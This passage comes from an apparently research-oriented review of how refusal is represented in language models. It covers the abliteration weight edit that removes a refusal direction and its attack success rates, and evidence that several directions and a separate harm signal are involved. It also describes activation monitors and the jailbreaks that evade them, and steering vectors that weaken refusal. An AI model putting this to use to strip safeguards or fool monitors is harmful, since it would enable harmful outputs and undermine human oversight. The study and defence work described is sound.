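Directional ablation as described so far needs software that intervenes at every layer. Arditi and colleagues proved that a user can get the same result by editing the weights once. This works because the residual stream is a sum. If none of its terms has a component along r̂, the total has none either.

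Each term comes from a matrix W that writes to the stream, and the edit removes the refusal direction from everything the matrix can write:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

To see why this is equivalent, suppose a layer adds Wt to the stream x. Ablating the result gives

(x + Wt) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r̂r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

where r̂ᵀx is another way of writing r̂ · x. If the earlier matrices have the same edit, x has no component along r̂, so the first bracket is just x. The second bracket is W′. The edited model therefore computes the same activations as the original model under ablation, and the measured effects on refusal apply to both.

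The permanent version is commonly called abliteration. An edited model runs at normal speed on ordinary software, and its users don't need to know how the edit works.

The proof assumes that a layer's output is added to the residual stream unchanged. Some models normalise the output first, which reintroduces part of the erased direction. However, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found no uniform increase in the difficulty of abliteration across five pairs of older and newer models.

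### Attack success and the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with other attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for judging whether an attack succeeded. The table gives attack success rates. The prompt search in the last column optimises a separate string for each request. The figures for prompt search and for no attack were both measured with the default system prompt.

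| Model | No attack | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to be safe and avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only calls it a helpful assistant. The edited Qwen 7B still reached a 75.5% success rate with Llama-2's prompt, so the difference in prompts does not explain the results. The researchers then tried 12 system prompts on both 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2's success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2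 seems to follow system prompts more closely in general.

Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher Llama-2 figures, measured without it, reflect the practical risk. The lower figures complicate the claim that a single direction controls refusal, because the edited model still avoids most harmful answers when the system prompt tells it to be safe. It must therefore have some other way of avoiding them.

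### Stopping refusal without seeking harm

A negative weight on an aligned model's logits pushes every token choice away from the tokens the aligned model scores highly, so Zhou and colleagues' reversed models gave abusive replies even to innocent questions. Ablation only sets the activations' component along the refusal direction to zero. In most models, that component is already small for harmless requests, so ablation removes little.

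On a random sample of harmless requests, the edited Llama-3-8B often gave the same answer as the original model. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3-70B offered to help, then explained that the evidence shows the opposite.

Removing the refusal direction does not push a model towards harm, but it probably makes the model more useful to someone with a harmful purpose than reversing its safety alignment would. This is because the output of a model that has only lost its refusals is still an attempt to answer the question.

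Other experiments suggest that a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed two directions in Llama and Qwen models. The harmfulness direction came from activations at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the request. They then asked the models, at the end of harmless requests, whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", even though it makes models refuse harmless requests.

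That experiment added the refusal direction, whereas Reblitz-Richardson erased it from OLMo-3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgement scores with and without the direction were nearly the same (0.73 and 0.75). The low starting rate makes this a modest test of removal, but the stable judgement scores agree with the findings of Zhao, Huang and colleagues. A model's ability to recognise harm offers no protection if it no longer affects whether the model answers.

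Removing the refusal direction can also leave the content of a model's answers unchanged. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested the common assumption that a model without refusals is free of political censorship. Ko compared a heavily compressed Qwen model with an abliterated version. The edit ended every refusal to discuss 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, but the edited model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China in all three scripts tested.

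### Effects on ability and truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues describe the edit as having minimal effect on other capabilities. For the largest model in each family, the benchmark scores changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Grade-school mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
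| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most changes in the first two columns are within measurement noise. Smaller models sometimes lost more; Qwen 7B, for example, dropped 6.3 points in mathematics. TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

TruthfulQA scores fell in every model. The researchers suggest this is because many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3-8B rejected the premise. The edited model said there was no definitive proof, but suggested why governments might hide the truth. Declining a request and challenging a false premise may therefore depend partly on the same component.

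How much ability a model loses also depends on the editing method. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) applied several variants to the same models. One variant lowered Yi-1.5-9B's grade-school mathematics score by 18.8 points, to 52.1%, while another left it at 72.4%, slightly above the original. An editor can therefore avoid a large loss, but users who download an edited model cannot assume that its editor did so.

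### An edited model for a criminal court

Some people have legitimate reasons to remove refusals. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use locally run models to draft translations and summaries, and their criminal cases contain detailed descriptions of violent and sexual offences. Models sometimes refuse to process these texts or add warnings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 5,200 translation and summary requests built from 100 extracts of public rulings.

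Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.8% of these requests, and abliteration reduced that to zero. Unwanted disclaimers fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. Three judge models rated the edited model's translations only 0.01 to 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers noticed that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence from its summaries, while the edited model kept them.

The edit had larger effects outside the court's own tasks. The model's TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, although its scores on three other benchmarks of general ability changed by less than one point. Attack success on HarmBench rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, and reached 82.5% for a different, public abliterated version of the same model. This may matter little for a tool that only court staff can use, but it would matter a great deal for a public service. Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that a gentler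 remedy, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court as the user, halved refusals on a sample of difficult requests.

Abliteration is an imprecise way to correct mistaken refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that erasing the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than mistaken refusals of harmless ones. This happens because the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly in the model's activations.

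### Changes on tasks without refusals

Benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics can miss changes in how a model describes itself or makes decisions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a change in how Gemma 3 27B describes itself. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The original model said yes in 10.8% of these trials and never said yes when nothing had been injected. The researchers suspected that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that these denials use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. With the refusal direction erased, the model detected 63.8% of the injections and gave false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without one. Four other models showed similar results.

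*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026) examines whether abliteration changes a model's decisions. The study compared the original versions of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with modified versions, both abliterated by the same editor. Each version predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, five times per stock each week for 18 successive weeks. This gave 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all. All versions received the same analysts' briefs and the same debate transcript for each stock. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

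Fafuła chose this task because weekly stock movements are close to unpredictable. Neither of two versions being compared has much skill to lose, so a consistent difference between them should reflect a change in inclination. No version predicted well enough to beat simply holding the stocks.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "rise" predictions | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
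| Length of the model's self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła registered this prediction before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for both models (8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen). The increase appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so the period's rising market does not explain it.

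The longer self-criticism and the loss of uncertainty words also appeared in both models, but these findings are exploratory. Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run. Another registered prediction, that abliteration would make very low confidence rarer, failed because almost no decision in any version had such low confidence.

Average confidence rose clearly in one model and hardly changed in Gemma, where it fell by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fafuła emphasises that the two moved in opposite directions, but Gemma's fall is too small for that to be the main contrast.

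In an earlier pilot, the two versions of a model had been compressed with different methods, and a cleaner test did not reproduce the pilot's main finding. In the main study, the edited Gemma came with an outdated formatting template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded those results and ran that version again. Other comparisons of abliterated models may contain similar unnoticed errors.

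The study covers one task, in Polish, with the model acting as a fund's research director. The same editor made both edited models and has not fully disclosed the procedure. Fafuła did not erase an unrelated direction for comparison, so the added optimism could come from removing the refusal direction specifically or from any edit of similar size.

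## Whether refusal is one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can be enough to switch refusal on or off. Their results don't establish whether other directions would work as well, or whether every refusal depends on the same direction.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions by optimisation instead of subtracting average activations. To count, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as more of it was added, and erasing it had to make the model answer harmful requests while barely changing its replies to harmless ones.

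Erasing the optimised directions reduced truthfulness less. In Qwen 2.5 14B, erasing the direction computed from averages lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while erasing the optimised one lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller with the optimised directions. Some of the loss of truthfulness in abliterated models therefore comes from using an imprecise direction rather than from removing refusal itself.

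The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the basis vectors b have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, no λ is negative, and at least one is above zero. Every direction in the cone should meet both conditions. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It contains 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂, because a negative coefficient could work against refusal.

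Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and erased each in turn. As they added dimensions, they found more directions whose erasure did little to stop refusals, especially in small models. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on how many weak directions one accepts.

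Finding a cone also doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a harmful request produces a component of 5 along b₁ and 5 along b₂, a harmless request produces 0 along both, and the model refuses whenever the two components add up to more than 7. Erasing either b₁ or b₂ leaves a sum of 5, which is too low for a refusal, and erasing any direction between them leaves even less. Adding 8 units of any of these directions to the harmless request raises its sum to at least 8, which triggers a refusal. Every direction in the cone is therefore necessary and sufficient in Arditi and colleagues' sense, even though the model's decision depends on a single number.

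### Why directions at right angles can still interact

If two directions r and v are at right angles, erasing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged. But later layers take the altered activation as input, so the erasure can change the r component there. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along v and 3 along r, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The r component would normally rise to 5, but with v erased it stays at 3.

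Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between the refusal direction computed from averages and another they found at right angles to it. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if erasing either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations at any layer examined.

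Several refusal directions passed this test. Their success rates declined as the search continued but stayed well above those for random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together stopped more refusals, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the original direction alone. Erasing several average-based directions from different layers did not give this improvement.

This is good evidence that several distinct signals contribute to refusal. It is weaker evidence for several separate decisions, because signals that add up to one decision, as in the example with the threshold of 7, would also pass the test and have a larger effect when erased together. The researchers also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the original refusal direction, so the search may have favoured variants of a mechanism they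 already knew.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar structure in Llama 3 8B. One dominant direction governed refusal, and smaller ones, linked to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, strengthened or weakened it.

Whether one direction is enough to control refusal seems to depend on the model. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested sets of one to five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction controlled refusals of harmful requests nearly as well as five, and three ways of computing it gave different directions that worked about equally well. But when the researchers instructed the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger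 (2026) found that erasing one direction was not enough to suppress refusal in the larger Qwen3 reasoning models, although adding the lesser directions barely induced refusal.

### Different grounds for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. The February 2026 study *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes or write hate speech, replies to questions that lack necessary information, replies to users who treat the model as human, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

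Despite these differences, adding each direction had much the same effect. The researchers used 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model was wrong on half of each group. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% on the harmless ones. The paper compares this shared effect to a single control knob.

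Those figures alone are weak evidence, since any vector strong enough to make a model refuse everything would give the same result. Refusals and over-refusals also rose together at lower strengths, which is stronger evidence. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. Some directions produced remarks that the model is not human, while others produced expressions of confusion or warnings about illegality.

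Erasing the directions revealed more of a difference than steering with them. Erasing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in four categories unrelated to safety. In a combined test, erasing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, while erasing the general safety direction ended only 2% to 14%. This small effect is hard to reconcile with the sharp drop in safety refusals, so the erasure results are less certain than the steering results.

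To see what the directions share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small set of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few kinds. So different directions can be different mixtures of largely the same features.

The 11 sets of prompts also differed in topic, which may exaggerate the distance between directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same form. Each group had one prompt about something the model could not know, one unsafe prompt, and an answerable counterpart to each. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where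 they were most alike.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason.

Finer control than this single knob is still possible. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that the direction for mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the direction for harmful requests. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Steering tailored to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and disturbed the justified ones less than erasing the general direction did. The trade-off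 between refusal and over-refusal thus comes from coarse interventions and need not apply to finer ones.

The evidence fits an explanation in which several signals feed a largely shared decision about whether to answer, and changing the shared part is often enough to change the outcome. The accounts would conflict only if "a single direction" meant that nothing else can control refusal, or that all refusals work alike, and the evidence contradicts both claims.

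### Recognising harm without refusing

One of those signals is presumably a judgement that the request is harmful, but a model can recognise harm and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who computed separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, first examined requests that models wrongly answered or wrongly refused. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but by the last token of the whole prompt they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Activations for harmful requests that a model answered thus resembled those for refused harmful requests at the first position and those for answered harmless requests at the second. The pattern was reversed for harmless requests that a model refused.

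In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of harm than the refusal direction did.

When the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, the possible answers were "Certainly" and "No", and the researchers counted "No" as a refusal word. In a discussion of their post on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes a function, which is to produce words that mean refusal in context. The experiment shows that adding this direction does not make a model treat a request as harmful, since the model would then have answered "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the model's judgement stays intact, because adding the direction makes "No" more likely anyway.

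Several 2026 studies use other methods to separate recognising harm from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model that distinguished harmful from harmless requests most clearly in its middle layers. The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to that distinction at every layer, and grew about 37-fold towards the end of the network. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify harmful prompts from activations midway through a model, scoring 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In six cases, changing one later step of the computation still turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

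*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass the text through the same layers several times. When limited to one pass, a 1.4-billion-parameter model kept 96% of its ability to detect harm but only 16% of its refusal score. It also kept only 40% of its ability on ordinary tasks, so the change did not affect refusal alone.

Refusal may also use only part of what a model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3. Copying more of the model's moral information changed its moral judgements more, but changed its refusals hardly more than copying a single harm direction did. Refusal in Llama appeared to use broader moral information, so this result may not hold for every model family.

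### How the answer format affects refusal

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (November 2026) show that an ordinary change in how a question is asked can also keep a model from starting to refuse. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question from a standard benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity twice, once in its original multiple-choice format and once as an open question.

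Llama refused to answer the open-ended questions in about 10% of attempts, and Qwen in about 1%. When the questions were multiple choice, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest. A multiple-choice benchmark score therefore measures what a model knows and gives little evidence about whether it would refuse.

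In Llama, activations for the open-ended versions of frequently refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 to the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions, it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. When the researchers switched off the attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer, the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. This supports their view that choosing an answer competes with refusing. But the probability was around 50% without the required format, so these heads account for only a small part of the effect. In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads did not restore refusal.

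The researchers did not measure a harmfulness direction, so it is unclear whether the models represented the questions as harmful. The results do show that a model can use knowledge it would otherwise withhold while its refusal direction stays almost inactive.

### Consequences for robustness and monitoring

An attacker who erases one refusal direction from an open-weight model may leave some refusals in place, as in the larger Qwen3 models. But a developer who hardens a model against the loss of one known direction has not necessarily protected the others. The number of directions is therefore little evidence of safety unless someone also measures how the model behaves after an attacker removes several.

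Because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, another possible defence is to read the harm signal directly and block the reply when it is high. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, that checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harm signal also stayed largely unchanged after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. However, that fine-tuning targeted refusals, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could train against the harm signal instead.

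Some jailbreak prompts already weaken it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
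| Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A monitor that checks for harm only in the prompt would probably miss the reworded and disguised requests. One that also checks activations during the answer has a better chance of catching them, because the harm signal returns once the model is producing harmful text. The reworded requests are also evidence against a simple single-direction account of refusal, since the model answered them even though the refusal direction was active.

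Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the signals for harm and refusal together, so that recognising harm would more reliably lead to refusal. This cut the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks to between a fifth and a quarter of its original level in two models. They assumed that attackers cannot change the models' weights.

Results also vary by language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. In many languages where the models often complied with harmful requests, a classifier could still identify those requests from the models' activations, so a monitor could in principle catch what the refusal mechanism missed. In some of the languages with the least training data, the classifier's performance fell to near chance in the later layers, so a monitor would have little signal to use there.

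All of these monitors work only if someone other than the attacker runs the model. A company that serves a model through an API can read its activations and stop a reply, even if fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals.

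## How steering for other traits changes refusal

Developers and researchers also add vectors, called steering vectors, to a model's activations for purposes other than changing refusal, such as making the model more truthful, less flattering or more likely to answer in a fixed format. These vectors alter the same residual stream that carries the refusal signal, so they can unintentionally make the model more or less willing to answer harmful requests.

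### Contrastive activation addition

One widely used way to compute a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. For flattery, one answer might agree with a user's mistaken opinion and the other might correct it. The software runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer's letter appended, and records the activation at that letter. If p is a question, y₊ the answer with the trait and y₋ the answer without it, the vector is

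v = average of [h(p, y₊) − h(p, y₋)]

where h is the activation. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what the question itself contributes. To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of v to its activations:

x′ = x + m · v

A positive m strengthens the trait and a negative m weakens it. The refusal direction comes from a similar subtraction, but uses harmful and harmless requests. The CAA calculation doesn't keep v at right angles to that direction. A tendency to agree with users, for example, may well overlap with a tendency to do what they ask.

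### How a trait vector moves the refusal component

Cosine similarity measures the overlap between the two. If r̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then

cos(v, r̂) = (r̂ · v) / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. Adding m · v changes an activation's component along r̂ by m · |v| · cos(v, r̂), so a small overlap can matter if the vector is long.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, r̂ was (0.6, 0.8), and one harmful request had the activation (4, 7), with a component of 8 along r̂. Suppose a trait vector is (6, −8), which has length 10. Its dot product with r̂ is 3.6 − 6.4 = −2.8, so the cosine similarity is −0.28. Adding the vector moves the activation to (10, −1) and lowers its component along r̂ to 5.2. If the model refuses when this component is above 6 and answers otherwise, it now answers the request.

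Adding the vector lowers the average harmful request's component only from 11 to 8.2, so the model still refuses it. But if a jailbreak prompt had already lowered that component to 8, the same vector would push it below the threshold. Steering can therefore work in combination with a jailbreak prompt even when neither is enough alone. Subtracting the vector would raise every component by 2.8, and the model would begin to refuse some requests it normally answers.

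### An audit of six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5). They computed CAA vectors for nine traits not explicitly about refusal, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights.

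Each steered model received the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench in three versions: the plain request, a prefix injection version that told the model to begin with a given compliant sentence, and a refusal suppression version that forbade apologies and disclaimers. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised it. Steering against LGBTQ rights, or towards coordinating with other AI systems, tended to lower it, so a trait's effect is hard to predict from how dangerous it sounds. Steering against LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Reversing a steering vector's sign roughly reversed its effect on attack success.

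The average changes were much smaller than these extremes. The table shows the average size of the change in attack success across all traits and steering strengths, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the share of the variation between traits explained by cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
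| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 (66%) | 1.4 (2%) | 3.3 (88%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 (90%) | 2.8 (87%) | 4.9 (94%) |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 (85%) | 5.6 (87%) | 4.3 (64%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 (92%) | 13.5 (85%) | 8.2 (88%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 (61%) | 20.6 (91%) | 15.6 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 (84%) | 12.7 (88%) | 17.9 (91%) |

Without a jailbreak prompt, the change was typically under 15 points. The paper's opening illustration shows a much larger change, with self-awareness steering alone taking Qwen 14B from 4% to 42%. That model's average change on plain requests was 3.3 points, so the example can hardly be typical.

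The researchers obtained the bracketed figures by measuring how quickly attack success changed as they turned each trait up or down, then comparing that rate with the trait vector's overlap with the refusal direction. In the prefix-injection test, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and fell with those that pointed along it.

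Qwen 3B was the exception, at 2%. Steering barely changed that model's results under prefix injection, which left little variation to explain. Overlap predicted its behaviour reasonably well in the other two tests. Each of these percentages is based on only nine data points, one per trait, so the exact values are less informative than the pattern's recurrence across models.

Li and colleagues also found that the same overlap had a larger effect in larger models, and concluded that larger models are more sensitive to it. Part of the trend may instead come from larger models having longer vectors, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. A follow-up from August, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), used a smaller multiplier to train its correction for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than for the 7-billion one, because the 14-billion model's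 activations are larger.

### Where overlap falls short

Overlap with the refusal direction seems to explain only part of the damage. Li and colleagues subtracted the overlap from each trait vector before steering, using the same projection that directional ablation applies to activations. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25% in the six models. In the example, the subtraction turns (6, −8) into (7.68, −5.76), which has no component along r̂ and keeps 96% of the original length. Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the intended trait the altered vectors retained.

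So overlap with the refusal direction strongly predicts which vectors weaken refusal, but removing the overlap prevents only part of the weakening. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons: refusal depends on more than one direction, and later layers can rebuild the component removed from the vector. Vectors pointing against the refusal direction may also tend to share some other feature, such as agreeableness, that weakens refusal. The correlation would then be strong even though the overlap caused only some of the effect.

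Even random vectors can weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to the activations of several models that had refused every request in JailbreakBench. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 3.8%. The researchers also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and 817 of them made it answer at least one harmful request. One feature, for Portuguese, made the model reply in Portuguese but also turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The harmful features had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction.

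These rates are about as large as the average changes that Li and colleagues measured on plain requests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and vectors of different lengths, but any disturbance of the activations might produce much of the effect on plain requests. The geometric account is best supported when steering is combined with a jailbreak prompt and the effects are large.

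Some vectors may weaken refusal by changing how a reply begins. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might use to make a model more useful. One made models more compliant and raised attack success against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench from 2% to 38.5%. This is unsurprising, because they built the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers and reversing the sign. The other vector, which made models reply in JSON, a format for structured data, is more informative. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and attack success from 0% to 11.5%. When an automated method also searched for jailbreak prompts, attack success rose from 77% without steering to 89% with the JSON vector.

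Both vectors changed the models' next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens. A JSON reply opens with a bracket instead of an apology, so the format alone may keep a refusal from starting, much as multiple-choice questions do. Xiong and colleagues also report that JSON steering moved 58% of harmful prompts across a boundary separating them from harmless ones, but they drew that boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances.

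Steering also has side effects on behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods, including CAA, on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured the behaviours they had not targeted. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by between 25 points to the right and 28 points to the left, depending on the model. One form of it also made Llama-3.1-8B answer some harmful requests. Steering against refusal badly damaged the same model's everyday moral judgements but hardly affected Qwen's. Reasoning scores barely changed in any of the tests.

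Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so directions for different traits have to overlap, but their experiments do not test this. Applying a steering vector only to prompts that resemble its intended targets generally reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

### Separating the trait from its safety cost

Li and Kasneci argue that the part of a steering vector that damages safety is largely separate from the part that produces the trait. They search for a better direction to remove from the vector than the standard refusal direction, then stretch the corrected vector back to its original length. An optimisation procedure chooses the direction so that the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered model to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. The procedure also requires that the model's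 token probabilities on prompts about the trait stay close to those under the original vector, and that refusals of harmless requests do not increase. Whenever the model violates one of these two requirements, the procedure gives that requirement more weight.

"Reversing Safety Alignment at Inference Time with Logit and Activation Arithmetic" tests the method with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Each model receives plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used in the optimisation. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

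| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The corrected vectors kept most or all of their effect on the intended trait, which a judge model scored in open-ended answers. Their average effect was 105% of the original vectors' effect in Qwen-7B, 88% in Qwen-14B and 113% in Llama. The lowest result was about 75%, for steering Qwen-14B towards a trait instead of away from it. The rate of mistaken refusals on harmless requests that sound dangerous was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than the unsteered model's.

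Li and Kasneci report that attack success under the corrected vectors, averaged over the three traits, never rose more than five percentage points above the unsteered rate. But steering Llama strongly towards corrigibility with the corrected vector still raised the success rate of prefix injection by 12.5 points. The original vector had raised it by 47.2 points.

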